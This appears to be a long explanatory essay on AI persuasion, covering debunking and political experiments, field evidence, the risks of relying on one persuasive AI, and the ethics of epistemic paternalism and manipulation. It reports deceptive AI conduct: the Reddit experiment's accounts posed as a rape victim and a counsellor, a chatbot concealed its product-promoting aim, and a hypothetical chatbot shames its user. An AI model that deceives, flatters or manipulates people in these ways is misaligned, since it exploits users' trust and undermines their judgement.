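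People may not choose the kind of practice that teaches them most. Participants who had searched alone rated their follow-up session 3.5 out of 5, while every other session averaged at least 4.4. Many of the eight people interviewed about Althea had given up within five minutes when checking a claim with ordinary web tools. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has an obvious reason to give them the answer.

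An operator could still correct a belief first and teach the skill later. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that a chatbot demonstrate the whole procedure once, then leave more and more of the steps to the user over several claims on different days. With the Moon-landing believer, it could begin by explaining the missing stars in full. A week later, it could show them another odd photograph and ask what they would need to know about the camera. None of these trials tested this approach. It would suit only people with the time and interest to come back, and not someone who needs correct information to decide about a vaccine this afternoon.

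## Does AI persuasion change beliefs outside experiments?

The people in the debunking and political experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers usually paid them. Outside a study, someone who believes the Moon landings were faked can ignore the chatbot, close the window after one reply, or go back to friends who share the belief.

### Why the effects may shrink

Participants in experiments are usually paid, which gives them a reason to keep reading. Nobody in the conversation argues for the other side, whereas someone who repeats the chatbot's explanation at home may hear new objections. Most studies also measure beliefs within minutes, before people have had time to forget what they read or hear someone dispute it.

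Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how much a chatbot's effect on people's views fades. The chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Afterward, participants' support for such policies was 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale than that of people who had watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, the difference was 0.21 points. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had almost the same effect at both times, so the fading was not unique to chatbots.

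Chen and colleagues also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in an experiment would remain if people instead saw it as a YouTube advertisement they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The question did not cover chatbots. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end, so chatbots may lose less of their effect.

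AI persuasion can affect what people do as well as the attitudes they report. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so we can't predict from a large change in belief how many people will act on it.

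Real conversations may also come with warnings that experiments leave out. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested political conversations and found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In one version, participants saw the chatbot's actual instructions before the conversation. The overall result is clearer than the one Costello and colleagues got when they warned conspiracy believers.

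### Who agrees to talk?

Chen and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to test whether AI persuasion changes beliefs outside experiments. One ad offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot, and 8,253 users saw it. Of those users, 102 (1.2%) typed at least one statement to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) typed at least two.

Many of the more than 8,000 people who didn't talk to the AI probably scrolled past the offer without reading it, as people do with most advertisements, rather than refusing it. The figure shows how hard it is to get strangers' attention. It doesn't measure how they feel about chatbots, because the researchers didn't run a matching advertisement for a conversation with a person.

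In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them, through either a human or a chatbot. Their average interest in talking was a little below the middle of a seven-point scale and almost the same for humans and chatbots. However, they found the chatbot less acceptable by more than half a point and said they would be more likely to avoid future contact with campaigns. Participants were reacting to a description, and people who express some interest in a survey may still ignore a real invitation.

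Chen and colleagues also estimated, in a finding Simon cites, that chatbots can persuade voters more cheaply than traditional campaigning. But they assumed that video advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, the lowest figure any of their experts gave, while chatbots keep all of theirs. If advertisements kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, much less than a chatbot.

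Low response rates seriously hinder an operator trying to find and correct conspiracy believers. They matter less when believers ask a chatbot about the Moon landings on their own initiative. But believers who ask may already have doubts about the conspiracy theory, and the most certain may never think to ask.

### Where is the effect on elections?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuasion has had no visible effects on politics, though the experiments might lead us to expect some by now. Tadepalli accepts that AI now out-persuades expert humans in experiments, but calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source.

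Tadepalli's main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

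Some campaigns also used chatbots to exchange texts with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day, and even a candidate who described himself as "personally pretty against AI" had adopted one. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

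OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This is good evidence that AI has not made it easy to reach people, but much weaker evidence about whether it can persuade people who are already listening. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and the final polls would already include any voters the advertisements had persuaded by then.

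An election result is also too crude to measure the chatbots' effect. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% respond, and the conversations win over 5% of those who do, which is roughly the lasting effect in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. The campaign gains 850 votes, or less than a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice in the results even if the conversations were as persuasive as they are in the laboratory.

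In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives a best guess that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a median human and that of a median professional. The experiments suggest it is at the top of that range or above, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world. Linch also doubts how far one of the experimental results applies elsewhere. AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers, but the donations were fractions of a pound.

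Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than changing someone's mind in conversation, including attracting attention, building relationships and starting new ideologies. An AI could be worse than professionals at all of those things and still be better at correcting a belief once a conversation has started. Many people who could benefit from a persuasive AI may not have tried one, or may have used it badly, which could also explain its limited impact. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the largest political experiments, calls the real-world effects uncertain.

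### Slow or unnoticed influence

Tadepalli asks whether readers have ever seen AI persuasion work on the internet. But people wouldn't notice the most successful cases, because a persuasive comment written by an AI would look like one written by a person. Published reports on influence operations have a similar limitation, since they cover only those that somebody caught.

Influence could also build up through repeated use. Jones and Bergen describe how people who treat a chatbot as an assistant, a colleague or a partner might trust and defer to it. This would be especially worrying if advertisers could pay to control the chatbot's biases. Chen and colleagues studied only single conversations, but they also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

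A gradual effect of AI persuasion on beliefs would be hard to detect. If a chatbot moved its users' opinion on an issue by 0.2 points a month on a 100-point scale, no monthly survey would pick it up, but after five years the change would be 12 points. This assumes that each shift lasts, and many effects of political persuasion fade. A generally accurate chatbot could likewise correct many errors slowly without anyone being able to measure the benefit.

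There is some evidence that an AI can steer people while hiding its aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted particular products, and more than half of participants chose one of them even after being warned that the chatbot would do this. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, the share fell to 40.7%. Some people would have chosen those products anyway, and the study measured choices rather than beliefs.

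None of this shows that slow influence is happening. Jones and Bergen also consider the possibility that AI will make little difference, because advertisers, campaigns and governments have already spent decades refining their methods.

### The Reddit experiment

The closest thing to a field test of AI persuasion is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers secretly ran on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they award its writer a "delta".

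From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts. For each reply, language models wrote 16 drafts and another model chose the best. One version of the system received only the post, a second also received guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, and a third imitated comments that had earned deltas.

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the first version earned deltas for 17% of its comments, the second for 18% and the third for 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary users. No user suggested that the AI's comments were written by an AI.

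These posters weren't paid and could read other people's replies alongside the AI's, so the result is evidence that AI can persuade people outside the usual experiments. But because the posters had asked for counterarguments, the researchers didn't have to get their attention, which is where most campaigns fail.

The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison between the three versions, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. They also analysed only 478 posts, since users had deleted the others. If people were more likely to delete a post when the discussion didn't change their mind, the AI's success rates are too high.

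A delta shows that someone publicly acknowledged a change of view, but not that the new view was more accurate. For many posts, nobody could determine whether it was; one example in the draft, for instance, argued that teachers of subjects in high demand should earn more. The researchers also didn't test whether people understood the arguments, kept their new opinion or judged other claims better.

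Some users may also have awarded deltas because of invented personal experience. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Readers who gave weight to such testimony were reasoning sensibly from false information.

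The moderators condemned the researchers for experimenting on people without their consent, deceiving them and breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people, and the community depends on that trust.

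The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it said the risks were minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes in advance, but that its advice was not binding. The researchers decided not to publish.

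### What ordinary use can reveal

Most people who get information from a chatbot have asked it a question, rather than replied to a campaign or a hidden experimenter. Records of those questions, user surveys and studies that follow the same people over time could all provide some evidence of how the answers affect beliefs, but each has gaps.

When someone on a social media platform asks a chatbot whether a post is true, researchers can read the exchange and check the answer's accuracy, but they can't tell from it what the person believed beforehand or whether they accepted the answer. If the person then deletes the post, that suggests a change of mind, but they may have just deferred to the chatbot.

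Surveys can show how many people rely on chatbots for news or health advice, but not whether chatbots make their beliefs more accurate. Suppose 85% of regular users accept that the Moon landings happened, compared with 75% of everyone else. The chatbots may have corrected some people. But the same gap could appear without any chatbot changing anyone's mind, if people who trust scientists are more willing to use chatbots or if hoax believers stopped using them after being contradicted.

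A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can account for their initial beliefs but not fully for why some of them began using a chatbot. Someone who has started to doubt that the Moon landings were faked may turn to a chatbot because of those doubts, and might have given up the theory anyway. People answering an online survey can also ask the chatbot for the answers, which would make them seem to know more than they do.

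An experiment can be closer to ordinary use if participants ask their own questions. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 477 people each asked a question of what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the assistant more credible when it wrote more conversationally.

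Some participants also had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of those given the choice used it, and people who clicked became less trusting. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with. The experiment shows that style can affect trust in a false answer, but it does not show whether people would judge the next health claim better without the button.

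None of this field evidence distinguishes corrected beliefs from better judgement. Election results and response rates measure neither, and deltas record only a change of view on one subject. A panel study could distinguish them if it tested people's discernment without AI and accounted for who chooses to use a chatbot, for example by giving a random half of the participants free access for a year.

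## Is it safe to rely on an AI that persuades people of true things?

Whether it is safe to rely on an AI that persuades people of true things depends on what happens to its users when it is wrong. Correcting a false belief helps the person on that occasion. But people who let an AI settle one question are likely to bring it the next one, and by then it may be mistaken or controlled by someone else.

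### How an error reaches the user

The argument that this kind of reliance is unsafe has four steps:

1. People can usually tell whether a chatbot's answer addresses their reasons, but they take most of its facts on trust.
2. What they come to believe therefore depends mainly on what the chatbot argues.
3. What it argues depends on its training, its instructions and whoever controls them, and any of these can change without users knowing.
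4. If it starts to argue for something false, most of its users will therefore believe that too, however many truths it has taught them.

The first step is only partly true, because listeners filter out some errors but accept most of them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were confident of a correct answer were harder to mislead, but an AI that disagreed with people still persuaded them 71% of the time when its answer was false.

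The change described in the third step can happen overnight. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for conspiracy theories, while Grok 4 complied more often. If an app switched from GPT-5.2 to Grok 4, its users would lose that protection even though they were no more gullible than before.

A hidden aim is harder to discover than an ordinary mistake. An owner who wanted to influence one election would have good reason to keep the AI accurate about medicine, history and train times, because that accuracy keeps people using it. A thousand correct answers on those subjects would be poor evidence that its answers about the election were correct.

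*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes delegating an inquiry to an AI from letting the AI decide what to believe. Users who delegate only the inquiry draw their own conclusions and can reject what the AI finds. But the AI still chooses what to investigate, and the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could steer the judge's decision through that choice alone.

### One source for 101 people

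Relying on a single source also affects whether a group can notice mistakes. Suppose 101 people answer yes-or-no questions alone, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority should be wrong on only about one question in 77,000, because at least 51 people would have to make the same mistake.

If they all adopt the answers of an AI that is right 95% of the time, each person's accuracy rises by 25 percentage points. But the majority is now right only 95% of the time, because everyone is right or wrong together. Out of 1,000 questions, the AI gets 50 wrong, and nobody in the group disagrees with it on any of them. When they answered alone, a person who made a mistake would usually have found about 70 others who disagreed.

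The near-perfect majority is an example of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. The theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake on a question doesn't make anyone else's more likely. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) examines a standard way this assumption fails, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone.

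When the leader is wrong, only people who don't copy can be right. If each person copies with probability π and is otherwise right 70% of the time, the average share who are right is 0.7 × (1 − π), which is above half only when π is below about 29%. Karge's general formula gives the same limit. Below it, a large enough group will almost always outvote the leader's mistakes, but above it, making the group larger makes it more likely to repeat them.

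| How often each person copies the AI | Each person is right | Majority is right when the AI is wrong | Majority is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 20% of the time | 75% | 89% | 99.4% |
| 40% of the time | 80% | 5% | 95.3% |
| Always | 95% | 0% | 95% |

When people copy the AI on 40% of questions, the group has lost nearly all its ability to correct the AI, but each person has gained only 10 of the possible 25 points. Copying more often than that helps individuals a lot and does little further harm to the majority. In this example, copying rarely or always is better than copying at a rate in between.

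The loss of independence could also be easy to miss for someone comparing a few people's answers. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as everyone else, the correlation between two people's answers is π², which is only 0.08 at the 29% limit.

The example is too favourable to people who judge without the AI, though, because it assumes they judge independently. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that real judgements are often not independent and that social influence can amplify shared errors. People read the same newspapers and learned from the same textbooks long before they had chatbots. If all 101 had been copying a newspaper that was right 80% of the time, switching to the AI would have improved both their own accuracy and the majority's. The majority's accuracy also matters only for collective decisions, such as elections and jury verdicts, and does not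 help a patient who has to choose a treatment alone.

A group could also use the AI and keep some independence. Suppose 21 of the 101 people write down their own answers before they see the AI's. If their errors are independent of each other and of the AI's errors, their majority will be right about 97% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, the majority will disagree with the AI on about 49 of the AI's 50 mistakes and about 25 of its correct answers. The group can investigate those 74 questions, about two-thirds of which are AI mistakes, and accept the AI's answer on the rest. The check will catch fewer mistakes if people tend to get the same questions wrong as the AI.

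### A well-meaning AI with the wrong answer

Even an AI with an honest owner and no hidden aim could persuade people of something false. Somebody will probably find out if it is wrong about a bridge or a drug, but there may be no test that would reveal a mistake about ethics.

Suppose a developer wants to make an AI better at moral philosophy and asks professional philosophers to grade its arguments. The training will reward arguments that the philosophers find convincing, whether or not those arguments are correct. The AI could end up arguing for a mistaken moral theory more persuasively than anyone has before. Formal proofs would be easier to check, but they can settle only some moral questions.

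The developer could instead penalise the AI whenever it convinced graders of something the developer knows is false. If this worked, being convinced by the AI would be better evidence of truth. But the developer can apply the penalty only on questions whose answers it knows, and the AI might learn to argue badly just on those questions.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, Beth Barnes warns that training an AI on customers' reactions will tend to make it tell people what they want to hear. Even a careful attempt to make it truthful could lock in the biases of the people who decide what counts as true. If developers in the 1880s had trained an AI on the most respected opinions of their day, it might well have argued politely against votes for women.

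There is some evidence that chatbots can change moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. A chatbot then tried to change some of these ratings. On a nine-point scale, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for a stricter view and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for a more lenient one. Both changes remained two weeks later.

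Participants rated this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed its influence. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still give an average rating. The chatbot also pushed people towards the middle of the scale, except when their rating was already at the midpoint. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but the researchers report checks that rule this out as the explanation.

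A change in someone's values isn't necessarily harmful. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked how to prevent even "aligned" AI, which does what people intend, from unintentionally corrupting human values. One reply, *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, argues that living with AI will inevitably affect people's values, and that what one ethical system considers corruption, another considers improvement. It adds that working out what people would have valued without AI will become increasingly hard. This makes it difficult to say which changes are bad, but changes are still safer if people can reconsider them later.

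### How a belief could become locked in

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes Wei Dai's prediction that people will one day be able to give an AI any conclusion and any audience and get back the most convincing arguments. Kokotajlo expects ideologies to use such tools to keep members and win new ones. The largest ideologies would have the most money and data for improving their tools, so the world could end up with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

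Developers may also find it easier to build tools that persuade people than tools that protect them from persuasion. They can train a tool to persuade just by checking whether people end up agreeing, but nobody has a reliable test for telling manipulation from useful information, which they would need to train a tool to protect people.

The people who raised these worries did not think disaster was likely. Kokotajlo calls the essay speculation, expects gradual change, and gives a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment. Barnes guessed that persuasion was about a tenth as serious as the danger of AI systems seizing power. Both estimates predate today's chatbots, but also the evidence that reaching people is harder than persuading them.

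People could become locked in to partisan AIs without anyone lying. For example, each political camp might have an AI that shares its outlook. A more accurate AI might be available, but it would be slow and dull, and it would sometimes contradict every camp. The partisan AIs would answer everyday questions well, so their users would come to trust them on questions whose answers the users can't check. Companies would compete hard for undecided users and get better at keeping the ones they have. Eventually almost everyone would have chosen an AI, and hardly anyone would switch.

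Something similar could happen to one person using a helpful assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that closely matches its user's preferences earns their trust, so they use it more and it influences them more. But the assistant learned those preferences in the past, and its influence makes the preferences harder to outgrow.

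Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show mathematically how a population could become trapped in its beliefs. In their model, an AI and its users estimate an unknown quantity. Users gather their own evidence and tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Users treat the result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

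Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. If N is the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's stated belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's, the group locks in a false answer when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and one AI, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1, which means each side discounts the other's confidence by just under a factor of ten. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth.

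Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet than it looks for a chatbot with millions of users. Fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users also work against lock-in. The model assumes that users never realise the AI is repeating their own opinions back to them.

Qiu and colleagues looked for real effects in a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. In conversations with GPT-4, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied over time, but with GPT-3.5 Turbo they became more varied. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates. Something else may have changed around the same dates, though, and people who write about a narrower range of ideas haven't necessarily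 adopted false ones. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### The case for relying on it anyway

People can get stuck in false beliefs without any help from AI. Someone who believes NASA faked the Moon landings may have ignored every correction for twenty years before talking to a chatbot. A sufficiently persuasive AI can free them from that belief.

People may also be hard to manipulate. Barnes argues that evolution should have made humans good at resisting manipulation by strangers, and notes that only about 5% of Americans switched the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017. But the same essay warns that an AI people talk to every day may be more like an opinionated spouse than a stranger. Even then, the danger may be that people listen to it too little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI's effect on human reasoning to be positive overall, but warns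 that society may fail to take important discoveries seriously because of inertia, vested interests or stubborn resistance to AI persuasion.

Some false beliefs also kill people before anyone has time to teach better reasoning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Someone who could have talked a judge out of that belief in ten minutes should not have waited for the judge to learn to weigh evidence. The case of a cancer patient about to refuse chemotherapy in favour of ginger is similar. The trials of AI fact-checking found little lasting improvement in how people judged new claims, so refusing to persuade this patient would probably leave them with the false belief rather than give them a better way to correct it.

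Urgent correction can also help more people than it harms. Suppose 1,000 patients each face a different yes-or-no decision about treatment, and they are as accurate as the people in the earlier example. About 700 would choose correctly alone, and about 950 would with the AI. The 50 who are misled are harmed, but 250 more people make the right choice, and the AI's mistakes are spread across unrelated decisions.

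Now suppose the 1,000 people all face the same decision, with a 95% chance that everyone gets it right and a 5% chance that everyone gets it wrong. The average number of mistakes is still 50, but now all 1,000 people could be wrong at once. Whether that is worse depends on the decision. A society can recover if everyone believes the wrong date for a battle, but it may not if everyone supports the same disastrous war. Much of the disagreement about safety depends on which of these situations people have in mind.

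The main task may be to build AI advisers that deserve to be trusted, rather than less persuasive ones. Governments already depend on technical advisers, who often exaggerate the dangers in their own field, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little. This leads to bad decisions, but democracies have survived it. On this view, making AI advisers less persuasive would only make good advice less useful.

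That is a strong reply as long as politicians can follow the arguments and hear from advisers who disagree. It is weaker if one AI drafts the minister's briefing, summarises the objections, and helps a think tank and hundreds of constituents write to the minister. The minister would then be relying on one source while believing that many separate sources agreed, and an error by the AI could go unnoticed for the same reason as in the group of 101.

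### What makes reliance safer

Users are safer when they or others can check an AI's claims, even if few people do. If one person in a hundred looks up a claim and finds an error, a warning can protect any of the other 99 who hear and believe it. This works well for the claim that a rod held up the flag on the Moon, which people can check against photographs and mission records. Warnings help little when the AI gives each user a different argument in private, because an error that one person catches may never have appeared in anyone else's conversation.

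Asking a second AI helps if it makes different mistakes. Three independent systems that are each right 95% of the time would all be wrong on only about one yes-or-no question in 8,000. If they always made the same mistakes, they would all be wrong on one in 20. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that unanimous agreement looks the same to the user whether the advisers are all right or all wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues showing that different language models often agree on the same wrong answer. A rival AI with different training data and an owner who gains from exposing errors is therefore a better check than several similar models.

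Reliable advisers can often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will take each side about 61% of the time. A company that hides such splits to make its product's answers seem more certain removes one of the few signs that a user should check further.

It also matters whether people can undo the result. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a second conversation to reverse the effect of their misleading ones, so a new belief need not be permanent. But changing someone's mind back won't undo an operation or restore a constitution they voted to abolish. People should want more independent checks before acting on advice when they can't undo the result. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm, and a patient with a fast-growing tumour may do better to follow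 a fairly reliable AI today than a thoroughly tested one next year.

A track record helps most when it covers questions whose answers the AI's owner couldn't have known in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an AI could earn trust by making forecasts that people later check, and that this trust might extend to controversial questions that are harder to check. Barnes describes almost the same process as a way for an assistant to gain dangerous influence. Whether the extra trust is justified depends on whether the ability behind the good forecasts also produces good answers to the harder questions, and on whether the owner has more reason to slant those answers. A new model or a new owner should have to earn much of that trust again.

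*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that competition will favour honest models, because users will prefer them. This prediction is least plausible for moral and political questions, where users may think an AI that flatters them is more honest than one that tells them they are wrong.

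## When is it legitimate to install a correct belief in someone?

People can fairly complain about how someone else changed their minds, even if their new belief is true and does them no harm. Suppose three people who believe that NASA faked the Moon landings each talk to a different chatbot, and each gives a final rating of 2.

- The open chatbot announces that it will argue that the landings happened. It explains the missing stars and the rod in the flag. It also mentions that NASA lost the original tapes of the first moonwalk, and explains that copies of the broadcast survive.
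- The selective chatbot makes only true statements, but its operator has told it to use whatever will persuade this person and leave out anything that might feed their suspicions, such as the lost tapes.
- The shaming chatbot offers no evidence. It tells the person that their children must be embarrassed by them, and asks how they can insult the families of the three astronauts who died in the Apollo 1 fire. It continues until they give in.

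The three beliefs are now equally accurate, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how the operators treated these people. One way to find it is to imagine each person reading their chatbot's instructions afterwards. The person who talked to the open chatbot would learn nothing important. The one who talked to the selective chatbot might ask why nobody trusted them with the fact about the tapes, and the one who talked to the shaming chatbot might reasonably feel bullied.

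### Correcting people for their own good

Philosophers discuss such complaints under the heading of epistemic paternalism, a term from a 1991 article by Alvin Goldman. *Fighting falsity* (Aird, 2025) describes Goldman's main example, a rule of evidence in American federal courts that bars prosecutors from using a defendant's earlier crimes to help prove that the defendant committed the crime charged. The evidence may be true and relevant, but the rule excludes it because it could prejudice jurors and lead them to the wrong verdict.

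Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's book *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) gives the definition that most philosophers now use. A practice is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

- It interferes with people's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit.
- Those who interfere do not consult them about it.
- Those who interfere do so at least partly to make them epistemically better off, for example by giving them more true beliefs.

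Aird would replace "consult" with "get consent from", since someone could ask permission, hear "no" and interfere anyway.

By this definition, the open chatbot's operator is hardly being paternalistic, because the chatbot adds to what the person knows and leaves them free to look at anything else. The selective chatbot is more like the rule about earlier crimes, because it withholds a true fact from someone for their own good without asking them. The shaming chatbot hides nothing, but it interferes with how the person weighs what they already know.

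George Tsai argues in "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014) that even offering good reasons can be paternalistic, when the speaker doubts that the listener can find or weigh them alone and offers them before the listener has had a chance to try. A person who receives an uninvited correction under a social media post might object on these grounds, but a person who asks a chatbot about the Moon landings has no such complaint.

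Ahlstrom-Vij argues that some epistemic paternalism is justified because people overestimate their own judgement, so those who most need help are the least likely to ask for it or accept it. He still requires good evidence that the interference will very probably make some people epistemically better off and nobody worse off. The selective chatbot might fail this test, because if the person later hears about the lost tapes from a hoax theorist, they may conclude that everyone who defends NASA hides things.

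The autonomy objection is that people are entitled to make up their own minds, even when someone else could judge better. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished between treating someone as a person to reason with and treating them as something to manage or cure. An operator can skilfully manage someone into a correct belief and still fail to treat them as a person who can respond to reasons. The objection would apply to the shaming chatbot even if it never argued for anything false.

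The objection has limits, though. Few jurors feel insulted by the rule about earlier crimes, probably because it is public, applies to everyone, and lets lawyers for both sides argue over everything else. The objection is also weaker when the correction protects someone else. If a parent's false belief about a vaccine endangers a child, a persuader who acts for the child's sake isn't being paternalistic towards the parent. The Moon-landing believer endangers nobody, so there is much less reason to override their claim to be left alone.

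Defenders of paternalism can add that the believer's mind was never free from interference. The believer may have got the theory from a film that left out the rock samples and mocked anyone who trusted the government. But that doesn't clearly entitle the next persuader to use the same methods, since a bank, for example, still owes honesty to a customer whom someone else has swindled.

Another worry is who would do the correcting. Goldman himself urged caution about letting the state control information. Aird turns this into a puzzle about censoring misinformation and banning the people who spread it, and calls epistemic paternalism in this setting "a sword without a hilt". Only governments and very large companies can do either on a scale that matters, but Aird thinks neither can be relied on to serve people's epistemic interests. Social media companies profit from whatever keeps users on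 the site, and governments have misled their own citizens, for example about the evidence for the Iraq War.

The puzzle is less serious for persuasion. A university team can run a debunking chatbot without controlling what anyone else publishes, although it will probably rent the model from a large company and need a platform to reach many people. A persuader can also ask each listener's permission, which a censor can't do without defeating the purpose. Asking may not reduce the effect much for conspiracy theories, since warning believers that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly make it less persuasive. It may reduce the effect more in politics, where similar disclosures did make chatbots less persuasive.

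### What counts as manipulation?

Manipulation seems wrong even when it isn't paternalistic, but philosophers disagree about what it is. On one account, manipulators bypass people's capacity to reason; on another, they exploit a weakness, such as fear of disapproval. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and secretly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides (quoted in Kong 2025, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*).

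In a 1996 article, Robert Noggle argued that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulators themselves think appropriate. On this account, stirring up someone's jealousy is manipulative if the person doing it knows the jealousy is groundless, but not if they sincerely think it is justified.

| Manipulation is ... | Open chatbot | Selective chatbot | Shaming chatbot |
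|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Not clearly, since the person reasons about what they hear | Yes |
| Exploiting a weakness | No | Only if not knowing what it left out counts as a weakness | Yes |
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | No | Possibly, since the selection is hidden | No, if the person can see what it is doing |
| Trying to induce a mistake | No | Yes, if the operator thinks the omitted facts deserve some weight | Yes, unless the operator thinks the shame is deserved |

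The open chatbot is acceptable under every account. Two of the accounts don't rule out the shaming chatbot, but this doesn't make it acceptable. Someone who is openly badgered by a relative into agreeing can still object to the pressure. And even if an operator sincerely believes that hoax theorists should be ashamed, shame isn't evidence about the Moon landings.

Some appeals to emotion avoid this fault. Describing what measles can do to a child may frighten a parent, but the fear is relevant because the danger is a reason to consider the vaccine. By contrast, the grief of the Apollo 1 families is a reason to speak carefully about the astronauts, but it is not evidence about whether anyone walked on the Moon two years later.

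The selective chatbot is the hardest case, because every explanation leaves things out. Aird imagines a science communicator who cuts some safety statistics from an article about a vaccine, correctly expecting that they would give readers the wrong idea. True figures can easily mislead. Suppose 95% of a population has had a vaccine that prevents 90% of hospital admissions, and that 1% of unvaccinated people end up in hospital. Out of 100,000 people, 50 of the 5,000 unvaccinated and 95 of the 95,000 vaccinated will be hospitalized. About two-thirds of the patients will be vaccinated, and a reader who sees only that figure may decide that the vaccine doesn't work.

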